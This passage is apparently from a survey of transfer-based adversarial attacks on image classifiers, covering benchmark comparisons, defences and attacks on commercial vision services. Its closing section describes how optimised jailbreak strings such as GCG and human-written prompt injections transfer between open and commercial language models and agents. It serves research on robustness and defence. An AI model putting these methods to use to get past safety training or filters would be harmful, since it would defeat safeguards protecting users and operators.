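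Among the older techniques, random resizing and padding (DIM) works best, with SGM and LinBP close behind. ILA and TI barely improve on momentum. All of them are far less successful than the best recent attacks, and the gap is largest on transformers. DIM fooled ViT 27.5% of the time, compared with 63.2% for L2T and 90.6% for OPS. A convolutional surrogate evidently contains enough information to fool a transformer, although the older attacks use little of it. OPS needs much more computation than DIM, at least 26 gradients per step instead of one.

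### Two earlier evaluations

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced TA-Bench, which covers more than 30 attacks. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 attacks, mainly with others of the same kind. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presented the similarly named TAA-Bench, which provides open-source versions of ten attacks.

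The protocols differ in ways that matter:

| | Wang and colleagues | TA-Bench | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Main budget | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Steps | 10 | 100 | 10 for momentum attacks, 50 for other iterative ones |
| Transformed copies per step | Varies by attack | 1 | 5 |
| Surrogates | Mostly ResNet-50 | Ten networks | Mostly ResNet-50 |
| Version of TI | Blurred gradient | Random shifts | Random shifts |

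TA-Bench reports how accurately the victim models classify the altered images. All ten of its main networks classified the original photographs correctly, so an attack's success rate is 100% minus that accuracy. The figures below are success rates calculated this way.

All three studies rank plain I-FGSM, or its close relative PGD, near the bottom. They also found that geometric changes to the image improve transfer, and that adversarial examples made on convolutional surrogates transfer poorly to transformers. When Li and colleagues combined SGM with a set of random transformations on ResNet-50, 97% of the images fooled VGG-19 but only 52% fooled ViT-B. Images made on ViT-B fooled convolutional networks 63% to 72% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore recommend transformers as surrogates, although three transformers with the same architecture but different training gave noticeably different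 results.

The results for SGM and LinBP vary more between evaluations. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the two methods perform almost equally in the 2026 benchmark and in TA-Bench. Zhao and colleagues found LinBP much stronger, with 82.8% against Inception-v3 compared with 55.4% for SGM. However, they applied both methods' changes to the forward pass as well as the backward pass, so their versions differ slightly from the originals. They also give two different figures for SGM against DenseNet-121, 79.1% and 90.3%, without explaining the difference.

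### Is the oldest input transformation still the best?

Zhao and colleagues found that DI, the earliest of five input-transformation attacks, beat the other four when all five used the same number of copies. For images made on Inception-v3 and tested on ResNet-50, variance tuning (VT), which averages gradients over noisy copies, reached 68.6% with 20 copies. DI reached 65.4% with one copy, so comparing them at those settings favours VT. With 20 copies, DI reached 76.5%.

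The 2026 benchmark is compatible with this finding, even though Admix averages 56.6% there and DIM 49.6%, because DIM computes one gradient per step while Admix averages several. DEM, which averages gradients over five resized copies, reached 68.1%, although it also uses larger frames than DI. Zhao and colleagues probably underrate Admix, since they tested each attack's core idea alone and the original Admix also includes the scaled copies of SIM.

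DI changed the surrogate's score for its top label by 0.23, random shifts by 0.0017 and scaling by 0.00039. These measurements were meant to explain DI's success, but they only weakly support the idea that more varied inputs cause better transfer. DI changed the score more than a hundred times as much as random shifts did, yet shifts transferred nearly as well, with 96.9% against DenseNet-121 compared with DI's 99.0%. VT changed the score less than scaling did but transferred better.

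### Two attacks under one name

TIM's average is only half a point above MI-FGSM's because its gains against some targets are nearly cancelled by losses against others. Against DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model, TIM succeeded 32.3% of the time and MI-FGSM 13.3%. Against the transformer Swin, TIM succeeded 19.0% of the time and MI-FGSM 28.1%. TIM's success rate was also 7.5 points higher than MI-FGSM's against the guided denoiser and about six points lower against both PiT and MobileNet-v2.

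The frequency explanation of TI fits this pattern. Zhao and colleagues argue that DiffPure works poorly against smooth perturbations because the noise it learned to remove is fine-grained. Patch-wise I-FGSM, another attack in the 2026 benchmark, uses a fixed kernel to spread part of each change over neighbouring pixels. It shows a stronger version of the same trade-off, with success rates of 38.3% against DiffPure and 20.6% against Swin.

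Shifting the image instead of blurring the gradient has nearly the opposite effect. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, random shifts of up to two pixels raised PGD's success from 79.6% to 96.9% against DenseNet-121 and from 21.2% to 34.5% against ViT, but only from 13.1% to 16.1% against DiffPure. Those tests also used more steps and copies, so the comparison with the 2026 scores is indirect. Li and colleagues compared the two methods directly and found random shifts of up to three pixels more effective than a 7-pixel Gaussian kernel, so they used shifts throughout TA-Bench.

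Dong and colleagues derived the kernel as an approximation to shifting the image that takes less computation, but it seems to be a different attack, useful against different models. "TI" in a results table can refer to either version, so readers need to check which one the researchers ran.

### Why ILA barely beats its baseline

ILA's result is harder to reconcile with earlier work. Guo and colleagues found that ILA raised I-FGSM's average by 39 points with the same budget and the same source model, ResNet-50. In the 2026 benchmark, ILA leads MI-FGSM by about one point. It did about 11 points better on both VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, but four points worse on Inception-v3 and slightly worse against every defence.

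The baseline explains part of the difference. Earlier papers usually measured ILA's gain over I-FGSM, and ILA still gains almost 12 points over I-FGSM here. The benchmark normally adds momentum to attacks of this kind, and two earlier studies found that MI-FGSM provides a worse guide for ILA than I-FGSM does. But the baseline can't explain the whole difference, because ILA beat MI-FGSM by 7 to 17 points on all four undefended victims in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

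Those tests gave ILA 50 steps because attacks on hidden features had not converged after ten. Momentum attacks had converged by then, and further steps made some of them worse. A ten-step protocol therefore suits MI-FGSM but may stop ILA too early. In a related result, Li and colleagues found that the gradients from perturbation decay (ILPD) matched the victim model's better than I-FGSM's did, especially after the first 20 steps. ILPD still averaged about 63% in the ten-step benchmark, so a short run does not severely weaken every hidden-layer attack. ILA may be affected more because it needs a finished adversarial example before it can start.

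The choice of layer also matters. Zhao and colleagues got the best results from a middle stage of ResNet-50 and much worse ones from the last. TA-Bench tuned the layer on 500 separate photographs and found that the choice depended on the rest of the attack. For ILA on ResNet-50, it chose position 2 with plain I-FGSM and position 4 with stronger optimisation. On ViT-B, the choice moved from 4 to 12. A layer that works for one version of ILA may therefore be wrong for another, and Wang and colleagues give such settings only in their published code. The short run and the momentum guide seem the most likely causes, but the studies differ in too many ways to separate their effects.

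### Weak baselines

The strongest result in TA-Bench concerns what happens to an attack's advantage when the baseline improves. Li and colleagues searched through combinations of existing tricks. The best one applied random noise, random resizing and padding, and random shifts, dropped half of the perturbation's patches at each step, and used a variant of momentum. It needed only one gradient per step, the same as I-FGSM. They then added other attacks to both I-FGSM and this combination. These are the average success rates against nine victims, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16:

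| Added method | On I-FGSM | On the strong combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 84.7% |
| ILA | 46.5% | 84.6% |
| LinBP | 49.0% | 84.6% |
| SGM | 50.5% | 87.4% |
| FIA | 55.6% | 81.9% |
| NAA | 69.6% | 84.8% |

NAA tripled I-FGSM's success rate but did not improve the combination, and FIA made the combination worse. Only SGM improved it, and it did so with all eight surrogates that have skip connections. With EfficientNetV2 as the surrogate, SGM raised the combination's average success rate from 65% to 91%.

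Results from ResNet-50 alone would be misleading about the other methods, however. Averaged over all ten surrogates, ILA improved the combination from 77% to 82%. LinBP raised the combination's result from 81% to 95% with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, but lowered it from 65% to 24% with EfficientNetV2. The original LinBP experiments used older networks, so they could not have shown this.

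The choice of baseline also explains a disagreement about generative attacks, in which the attacker trains a second network to produce perturbations directly. Zhao and colleagues rank these attacks as the strongest overall, but they compared them mainly with single techniques. In TA-Bench, all seven generative attacks performed worse than the combination of random transformations. With a ResNet-152 surrogate and ε = 8, the best generative attack averaged 47% and the combination averaged 69%.

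### Unequal numbers of gradients

VT averages gradients from about 20 noisy copies of the image at every step. In the 2026 benchmark, it raises MI-FGSM's average from 38.3% to 52.7%. Li and colleagues compared VT with an attack that averaged gradients from the same number of noisy copies but left out VT's formula, and the simpler attack did better on average. The same happened with two other methods, which suggests that much of their reported improvement came from averaging.

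Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use, but their table compares attacks without holding computation equal. The ranking is useful to an attacker who has plenty of time and wants the highest success rate. It does not show which attack is best for a fixed amount of computation, and Guo and colleagues found that DIM and DEM beat OPS when running times were similar.

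### Old weights and unsaved images

Two networks with the same name can have different weights. Wang and colleagues note that the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used software library, were trained with stronger data augmentation and are harder to fool. An attack will therefore look better when tested on the old weights. The choice of weights may also matter for surrogates, since augmentation generally made them less useful in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

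Many researchers also pass the altered image directly to the victim model as an array of fractional numbers, but a real attacker has to save it as a file, which usually rounds the pixel values. For example, a pixel that starts at 120 and increases by two steps of 1.6 reaches 123.2, which an ordinary image file stores as 123. Wang and colleagues recommend saving images as PNG or JPG before testing them. The choice of format affects the test, since PNG keeps the rounded values exactly while JPG discards fine detail.

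Deployed classifiers often also resize each image and crop its edges, steps that many papers skip. Restoring them in TA-Bench lowered I-FGSM's average success rate from 13.8% to 12.2%, a drop of 1.6 percentage points, or about 12% of the original rate.

### What counts as a success, and what counts as equal

Defended networks misclassify more unaltered images, and some tables count these errors as successful attacks. One adversarially trained network in Zhao and colleagues' study misclassified 22.2% of the unaltered photographs. Its measured "attack success rate" was 22.1% for PGD, 22.9% for DI and 22.6% for ILA, so these attacks had almost no effect. Similar errors probably explain why the adversarially trained network in the 2026 benchmark has a score of about 40% under nearly every attack, including plain I-FGSM. If so, that benchmark's averages for defences overstate the effect of the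 attacks.

Attacks with the same ε can also differ in how visible their changes are. Zhao and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio of each attack's images at ε = 16. Converted to pixel values, their results give a root-mean-square change of about 10 for PGD and DI, 12.5 for ILA and 14.6 for MI-FGSM. As Dong and colleagues suspected, momentum uses more of the budget, which may explain some of its advantage. DI's advantage over PGD does not come from larger changes, since the two change pixels by about the same amount. In a user study, ten graduate students compared 3,000 pairs of images and judged those from generative attacks to have the lowest quality.

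Small samples are another problem in tests of commercial systems. Zhao and colleagues sent Google Cloud Vision 100 images per attack and counted any change in the top label. PGD changed 55 labels, DI 65 and the best generative attack 94. The generative attack clearly did better than the other two, but the ten-label difference between PGD and DI could easily be chance.

### Making the victim choose a particular label

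A targeted attack must produce one specific label out of a thousand, and networks that share weaknesses often assign different wrong labels to the same image. Zhao and colleagues argue that an untargeted attack can succeed just by disturbing a sensitive network, whereas a targeted attack has to add features that other networks classify as the target class.

Wang and colleagues gave targeted attacks 300 steps instead of ten, but extra steps alone are not enough. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the targeted success rates of MI-FGSM and a close variant never reached 3% and eventually fell as the steps increased. A momentum method with a one-step look-ahead kept improving and reached 9.4%.

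Another change concerns the loss. If z_j is the surrogate's logit for label j, p_j the corresponding probability and t the target, an attacker who minimises cross-entropy moves the image along

$$-\nabla_x J = (1 - p_t)\,\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j \ne t} p_j \,\nabla_x z_j$$

The Logit attack maximises the target's logit, z_t, so it follows ∇z_t. Cross-entropy multiplies that gradient by 1 − p_t, where p_t is the surrogate's probability for the target. When p_t is 0.99, the factor is only 0.01, and an attack that does not rescale its gradients almost stops. Signed steps avoid this slowdown because they ignore the gradient's overall size. Even with signed steps, however, cross-entropy also lowers the logits of the other labels. Their weights add up to 1 − p_t, so lowering them gets as much total weight as raising the target's logit. The victim may have different competing labels, in which case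 part of each step is wasted. The Logit attack does not include these labels in its loss, and its gradient is not scaled down as p_t rises.

The 2026 benchmark shows how much further other attacks have gone. All but L2T and ILPD in this table were designed for targets, and every attack used ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Targeted attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Seven undefended victims | Guided denoiser | Best result on the other four defences |
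|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 100.0% | 77.6% | 86.8% | 2.9% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 54.0% | 56.3% | 2.1% |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1% | 47.6% | 54.2% | 0.8% |
| Object-based diverse input | 98.8% | 21.9% | 31.6% | 0.3% |
| Logit | 57.2% | 14.6% | 32.6% | 0.1% |
| Self-universality | 100.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| ILPD | 14.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The benchmark has no result for plain cross-entropy with a single surrogate, so it does not isolate the effect of the logit loss. Clean feature mixup, which mixes the adversarial image's hidden features with those of unrelated clean images, does far better than the Logit attack. The Everywhere attack optimizes for the target class in many regions of the image at once.

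L2T, an untargeted method given a target, has the highest average score of all in Wang and colleagues' comparison. This does not support their conclusion that input transformations designed for targeted attacks generally outperform untargeted ones. Clean feature mixup's results support their other conclusion, that changing hidden features consistently works better than changing the output loss. But feature-space fine-tuning, which also attacks hidden features, averaged only 9.2% on the seven undefended victims, below the Logit attack's 14.6%.

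Using several surrogates does not guarantee targeted transfer either. A basic attack on an ensemble of four convolutional networks produced the chosen label at least 98.9% of the time on three of the ensemble's own members, but at most 0.9% of the time on the four transformers. An attack that sampled many variants of its surrogate reached 14.8% on ViT and 68.5% on Visformer. These results are consistent with the basic attack having overfitted to its four fixed surrogates.

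Against adversarial training, randomised smoothing, NRP and DiffPure, targeted success is close to zero for almost every method. The guided denoiser is a weaker defence, and L2T fools it more often than it fools most undefended networks. The targeted rates listed for OPS on the four stronger defences, 36% to 49%, may count any wrong label as a success, because they resemble the benchmark's untargeted rates for the same defences. They are also higher than the 13% to 34% OPS reached on undefended networks, and no other single-surrogate attack exceeded 0.3% on the adversarially trained network, where OPS scored 45.2%.

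## Which defences hold against transferred images

Defending a classifier against transferred images is easier than defending it against an attacker with full access. A transfer attacker can use only perturbations found on a surrogate, and a defender can collect examples of those in advance, whereas an attacker with full access can search the defended model itself for any remaining weakness.

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* (2023) divides defences into adversarial training, which changes the classifier, and purification, which tries to remove the perturbation before the image is classified.

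### Adversarial training and the one-step shortcut

Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low under the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training trains a network on images perturbed, within a set limit, to maximise its loss. Engineers usually approximate this maximum by running an iterative attack on the network as it trains. The network then has to rely less on the fragile features that many transferred images exploit.

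The extra gradients slow training, and the network loses accuracy on ordinary photographs. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested the most robust ResNet-50 in a public collection of defended ImageNet models. It classified 63.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 80.4% for an undefended network. Under the strongest of 264 transfer attacks, its accuracy fell to 36.2%, while the undefended network's fell to zero.

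The protection also fades quickly beyond the budget used in training. In *Defense That Attacks*, a DenseNet-121 trained with a budget of 2 pixel values classified 63.5% of unaltered images correctly. PGD with full access to the model lowered its accuracy to 33.3% at a budget of 2 and to 8.1% at a budget of 5.

Early adversarial training on ImageNet used one-step attacks to save computation. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that an Inception-v3 trained this way, which Kurakin and colleagues had expected to resist transferred images, was less robust than it appeared. Training can lower the loss by making the network robust, or by curving the loss surface near each image so that a one-step attack moves in a useless direction, which is called gradient masking.

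Taking a small random step before the gradient step moves the image out of the curved region. This raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. One-step images transferred from Inception-v4 produced an error rate of 36.3%, higher than the network's own gradient did without the random step, because Inception-v4's gradient was not masked. A model can therefore resist a weak attack that has full access to it and still be vulnerable to transferred images.

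### Training on other networks' adversarial examples

Ensemble adversarial training makes masking less rewarding. For each batch, the engineers make adversarial examples either on the network in training or on one of several fixed networks. The network in training cannot weaken examples made on the fixed ones. Tramèr and colleagues measured error rates with a budget of about 16 pixel values, using separate networks to make the transferred images:

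| Network and training | Unaltered images | One-step attack with full access | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception-v3, one-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception-v3, ensemble adversarial | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, one-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
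| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The defence reduced accuracy only slightly, but Inception-v3 needed 280 passes through the training data instead of 187. Computing the fixed networks' gradients in advance can reduce the computation needed for each batch. When attackers had full access to the model, iterative attacks and one-step attacks with a random start worked about as well as they had against one-step adversarial training.

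Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a network that resists the attacks used in training has bounded error against a future transfer attack, provided that attack is not "much stronger" on average. FGSM was the most successful attack in the 2017 tests, but later attacks were much stronger, and TI-DIM fooled the three best-known ensemble-trained networks 78% to 85% of the time.

A defence with a high average score can still fail against particular attacks. The winning defence in the NIPS 2017 contest averaged 95.3% accuracy but scored only 11.8% against the attack it handled worst. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly perturbed images before passing them to an ensemble-trained network.

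Sitawarin and colleagues trained their PubDef models on transferred images, without attacking the models being trained. They assumed an attacker who has only public surrogates and cannot query the victim repeatedly. For ImageNet, they used PGD images from three public networks: one trained normally, one trained adversarially and one trained to withstand image corruption. Using networks trained in different ways mattered more than using different architectures.

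The resulting ResNet-50 reached 78.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 63.0% under the worst of the 264 transfer attacks. Against only the attacks used in training, accuracy was 70.6%, so the unfamiliar attacks lowered it by less than eight points more. This suggests that many transfer attacks produce similar perturbations, although the test predates L2T and OPS. Training for 50 passes through the data took about half as long as ordinary adversarial training.

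PubDef gives no protection against an attacker with full access, since PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, the Square query attack reduced its accuracy from 96.1% to 8.8% with 1,000 queries per image. Adding random noise to the inputs raised accuracy under this attack to 79.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 88.9%. An operator would therefore need to keep the weights secret and defend separately against query attacks.

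### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, then no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is a straight-line length in pixel space. The guarantee holds even against an attacker with full access.

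Randomized smoothing's guarantee does not cover the perturbations common in transfer research. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5 and a top-class probability of p = 0.99 give a certified L2 radius of R ≈ 1.16. A perturbation that changes every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 16/255 has an L2 norm of 24.3. Certifying against it at the same p would require σ of about 10, which would hide the image. Smoothing may still stop transferred images at ε = 16/255, but only experiments can show how often.

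Each prediction requires many passes through the classifier. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) describes provable defences such as this one as often impractical because they require so much computation.

### Cleaning the image first

A denoiser estimates the perturbation E(x) in an image x and subtracts it, so the classifier receives x − E(x). *MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains E by passing cleaned images to a fixed classifier and adjusting E to lower the classification loss.

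A denoiser trained on one network's adversarial examples may fail to clean those made on another. On 64-pixel images from 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was about 7 points lower when the attacker used a surrogate network that was not used in training. MAPE reduced this gap to under 2 points by training on examples from ten kinds of network, and it tends to choose a dissimilar network at each step.

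Liu and colleagues also varied how much the attacker knows. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-34 at a budget of 8 pixel values. The attack, VNI-FGSM, combines variance tuning with a look-ahead form of momentum. In the "close copy" column, the attacker trains a surrogate with the same architecture and defence but a different random start.

| Defence | Unaltered images | Unrelated surrogate | Close copy | Full access |
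|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 58.4% | 55.6% | 29.0% | 16.3% |
| Guided denoiser (HGD) | 72.4% | 64.4% | 33.4% | 0.5% |
| MAPE | 74.9% | 69.9% | 51.3% | 2.3% |

MAPE does best until the attacker has full access. Only adversarial training then keeps much accuracy. A denoiser adds layers in front of the classifier, and an attacker who knows those layers can backpropagate through them. If a purifier is randomised, the attacker can average gradients over many draws. If it blocks gradients, the attacker can run it normally in the forward pass and use a simple approximation of it in the backward pass. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers propose defences and stronger attacks later bypass them.

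MAPE increases the number of parameters by about a third and takes roughly 9 milliseconds per image. Its training used only convolutional networks, and its accuracy against images made on a vision transformer was 64.3%, even though those images harmed the undefended classifier less. The tests did not include translation-invariant attacks or OPS.

With diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure, adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the original detail. Rebuilding the image requires many passes through the generative model, which takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues chose a simpler network partly for this reason. An attacker with full access can average gradients over the random noise. Purification also does not reliably stop the newest transfer attacks, since OPS averaged an 82% success rate against the five defences tested by Wang and colleagues.

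### When the surrogate is robust too

Most of these tests used undefended surrogates, but an attacker can also download a defended one. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) found that targeted examples transferred best from slightly robust convolutional networks, including to transformers. More robust surrogates worked better against defended victims. These results fit the trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity that Zhang and colleagues later described.

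The December 2025 study *Defense That Attacks* tested this on a larger scale. Its researchers adversarially trained 36 architectures with a budget of 2 pixel values. For the transfer test, they took four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two per class, at ε = 16. Their attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged as the image brightens from black. The victims' average accuracy was:

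| Victims | Unaltered images | Images from ordinary surrogates | Images from adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained victim models resisted images from ordinary surrogates fairly well, but their accuracy almost collapsed when the surrogate was adversarially trained too. The researchers conclude that widespread adversarial training could create a shared weakness. However, the gap between adversarially trained and ordinary victims partly reflects their different starting accuracy, since images from robust surrogates lowered the accuracy of both by about 51 or 52 percentage points.

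Robust surrogates also did better against ordinary victims in 27 of the 32 pairs. Three of the five exceptions were pairs of networks from the same family, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, where an ordinary surrogate already resembles its victim.

Fenaux and colleagues found the opposite for undefended victims. They ran nine attacks across 181 models, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, undefended victims had an average error rate of 57.4% when the surrogates were also undefended and 32.4% when the surrogate was a moderately robust defended model. Against defended victims, the defended surrogate was slightly more effective, causing an error rate of 32.6%, compared with 30.0% for undefended surrogates. These rates include mistakes on unaltered images, which were 24.2% for undefended victims and 28.3% for defended ones.

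Differences in the strength of adversarial training may explain the conflict. A training budget of 2 makes a network only slightly robust, and the surrogates of Fenaux and colleagues were probably more robust than that. Their result with the LGV attack also suggests this explanation. LGV keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate, which may undo its robustness, and it caused a 55.0% error rate in undefended ImageNet victims even when it started from the defended surrogate. But the two studies also used different attacks and budgets, so the cause remains uncertain.

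Both studies found that an undefended surrogate is a poor test of a defended victim. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker choose the best attack and use either a defended or an undefended surrogate, the expected error rate rose by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. Benchmarks that use only undefended surrogates therefore make defences look stronger than they are.

### Does it pay to hide a defence?

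If matching the victim helps the attacker, a company might gain by not revealing whether its model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues studied this as a game in which the attacker chooses a surrogate and the company chooses a model. With VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the victim's error rates are:

| | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

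If the company announces its choice, it should deploy a defended model. The attacker then picks a defended surrogate and causes 36.41% errors. If the company stays silent, it can do slightly better by choosing an undefended model with probability 21.53%. Both surrogates then produce the same expected error rate:

$$0.2153 \times 58.16 + 0.7847 \times 30.01 \;\approx\; 0.2153 \times 34.84 + 0.7847 \times 36.41 \;\approx\; 36.07$$

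Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by 0.34 points. Disclosure raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among all nine attacks, disclosure raised the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet and did not raise it on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security. Their figures support this, but revealing that a model is defended reduces security only slightly. To avoid that loss, the company would sometimes have to deploy an undefended model, which is hard to justify for such a small gain. Revealing the design of a defence may reduce security far more. In the MAPE tests, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 51.3% when the attacker could train a close copy.

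### Attacks on commercial services

Transfer is harder against deployed classifiers than against the models attacked in laboratory studies. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) lists several reasons. The attacker does not know the architecture or training data, and the service uses its own labels and usually returns several at once. For example, Amazon's service labelled a photograph of a baseball "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. The usual rule of checking only the top label would count this correct answer as an error.

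Mao and colleagues mapped each service's labels to their own classes by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if no acceptable label remained above a confidence threshold. Across many combinations of surrogate and attack, misclassification rates averaged 23.2% for Google, 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for Amazon and 6.4% for Alibaba. The researchers warn against ranking the services by these figures, because the classes and label maps were limited.

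The attacks used neither input diversity nor any of the other transfer techniques, and the surrogates had learned only ten classes. FGSM caused an error rate about seven points higher than PGD did, so the tendency of iterative attacks to overfit appears on commercial systems too.

Stronger attacks succeed much more often, though by a looser measure. *StyLess* (2023) reports that, in a test on 1,000 photographs, adversarial images made on ResNet-50 changed Google Cloud Vision's top label 75.6% of the time with a baseline attack and 85.2% with a new method. This measure would count a change from "Sports" to "Baseball" as a success, so the rates overstate how often the attacks cause serious errors.

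Unknown preprocessing seems to be a smaller obstacle, at least for ordinary resizing and cropping, which made little difference in TA-Bench. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) note in *S4ST* that most vision models are trained on images at many scales, and argue that this makes attacks based on rescaling transfer well. They tuned their attack using only the surrogate, whereas many earlier methods relied on feedback from victim models, which a real attacker would lack. Their attack still produced the chosen label 83.0% of the time on average in laboratory tests, and they report that it also transfers to commercial services.

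The danger posed by a given success rate depends on what happens when an attempt fails. At Alibaba's average of 6.4%, an attacker who sent 20 different images would have about a 73% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. That would be enough to get a banned picture past a filter that takes no action after failed attempts, but it would be much less useful against a login system that locks the account after the first suspicious image.

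## Transfer attacks and black-box jailbreaks of language models

A jailbreak is an input that leads a safety-trained language model to give output it was trained to refuse, such as practical help with a serious crime. Someone who wants to jailbreak a commercial model usually cannot see its parameters or gradients. They may instead optimise a prompt on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and hope that it also works on the closed one. This is the same gamble that a transfer attacker takes with images, but most of the details differ:

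| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Pixel values, in small steps | Tokens (words or pieces of words), which can only be swapped whole |
| Goal | A wrong label | A whole answer that is both harmful and useful |
| Limit on the change | The budget ε | No natural limit |
| Surrogate and victim | Classifiers trained for the same task, often on the same photographs | Models with different data and safety training, sometimes behind filters |
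| How researchers check success | They compare two labels | A person or another model judges the answer |

Jailbreaks are hard to compare because text has no equivalent of the ε limit on image perturbations. At ε = 16 a person still recognises the photograph, so a changed label is clearly an error by the network. In text, one new word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a long string of nonsense may leave it intact. A jailbreak also has a more demanding goal than causing a wrong label, which makes it closer to a targeted attack, although many different answers would count as success.

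Gradients are also less reliable for discrete text, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and replacing a token is a much larger change. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied ideas from the skip gradient method and the intermediate-level attack to prompt optimisation, on the grounds that the gradient misrepresents the effect of a new token even on the attacker's own model, much as a surrogate's gradient misrepresents the victim's behaviour. The paper reported higher success, but mainly with full access to the model under attack, so its results are only limited evidence that these ideas help jailbreaks transfer.

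### How reliably do optimised prompts transfer?

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated search for a short string that makes a model comply when someone adds it to a harmful request. Strings found on open models also worked on commercial ones, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many researchers came to believe such strings transfer universally.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that belief on 13 open models. They ran the search three times on each of three groups of surrogates that had worked in the 2023 study. They measured how much a string raised the share of requests that a model answered harmfully, so harmful answers the model gave without the string did not count as successes.

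The strings transferred to some models but almost never to those trained for safety with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. For three such models, including Llama2-7B-Chat, the average increase was zero. Strings made on Llama2-7B-Chat did not transfer to its 13-billion-parameter version. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They do not claim that transferable strings don't exist, and they point out that companies may have patched their models or added filters since 2023.

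This failure is partly different from the overfitting in image attacks, because GCG often failed even on the model it was optimising against. Strings optimised directly on Llama2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, and strings that barely work on their own surrogate are a poor test of transfer. Later searches, including the one by Li and colleagues, did better on Llama 2, so some of the model's apparent robustness was due to GCG's weak search.

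Meade and colleagues also studied models that had learned to refuse solely by imitating example answers. One of these gave harmful answers to 2.1% of plain harmful requests, averaged over five benchmarks, but models of this kind were still highly susceptible to optimised strings. A developer therefore can't infer robustness from how often a model refuses plain harmful requests.

In more recent work, transfer success still varies by target model. *JailBound* (2026) reports that optimised prompts transferred best to several open models, less well to Google's Gemini, and worst to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It suggests that the most aggressively optimised prompts may overfit to their source model.

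### Attacks that beat the strongest models

Attacks written by people can transfer much more widely. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public contest in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. Prompt injection has a different goal from jailbreaking, but the contest gives unusually broad evidence on transfer between commercial models. The researchers re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models in the contest, which dated from 2025, and on two others.

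Transfer rates depended on which model an attack had first succeeded against. The 44 attacks that had first succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had first succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus, but they worked on other vulnerable models 25% to 64% of the time.

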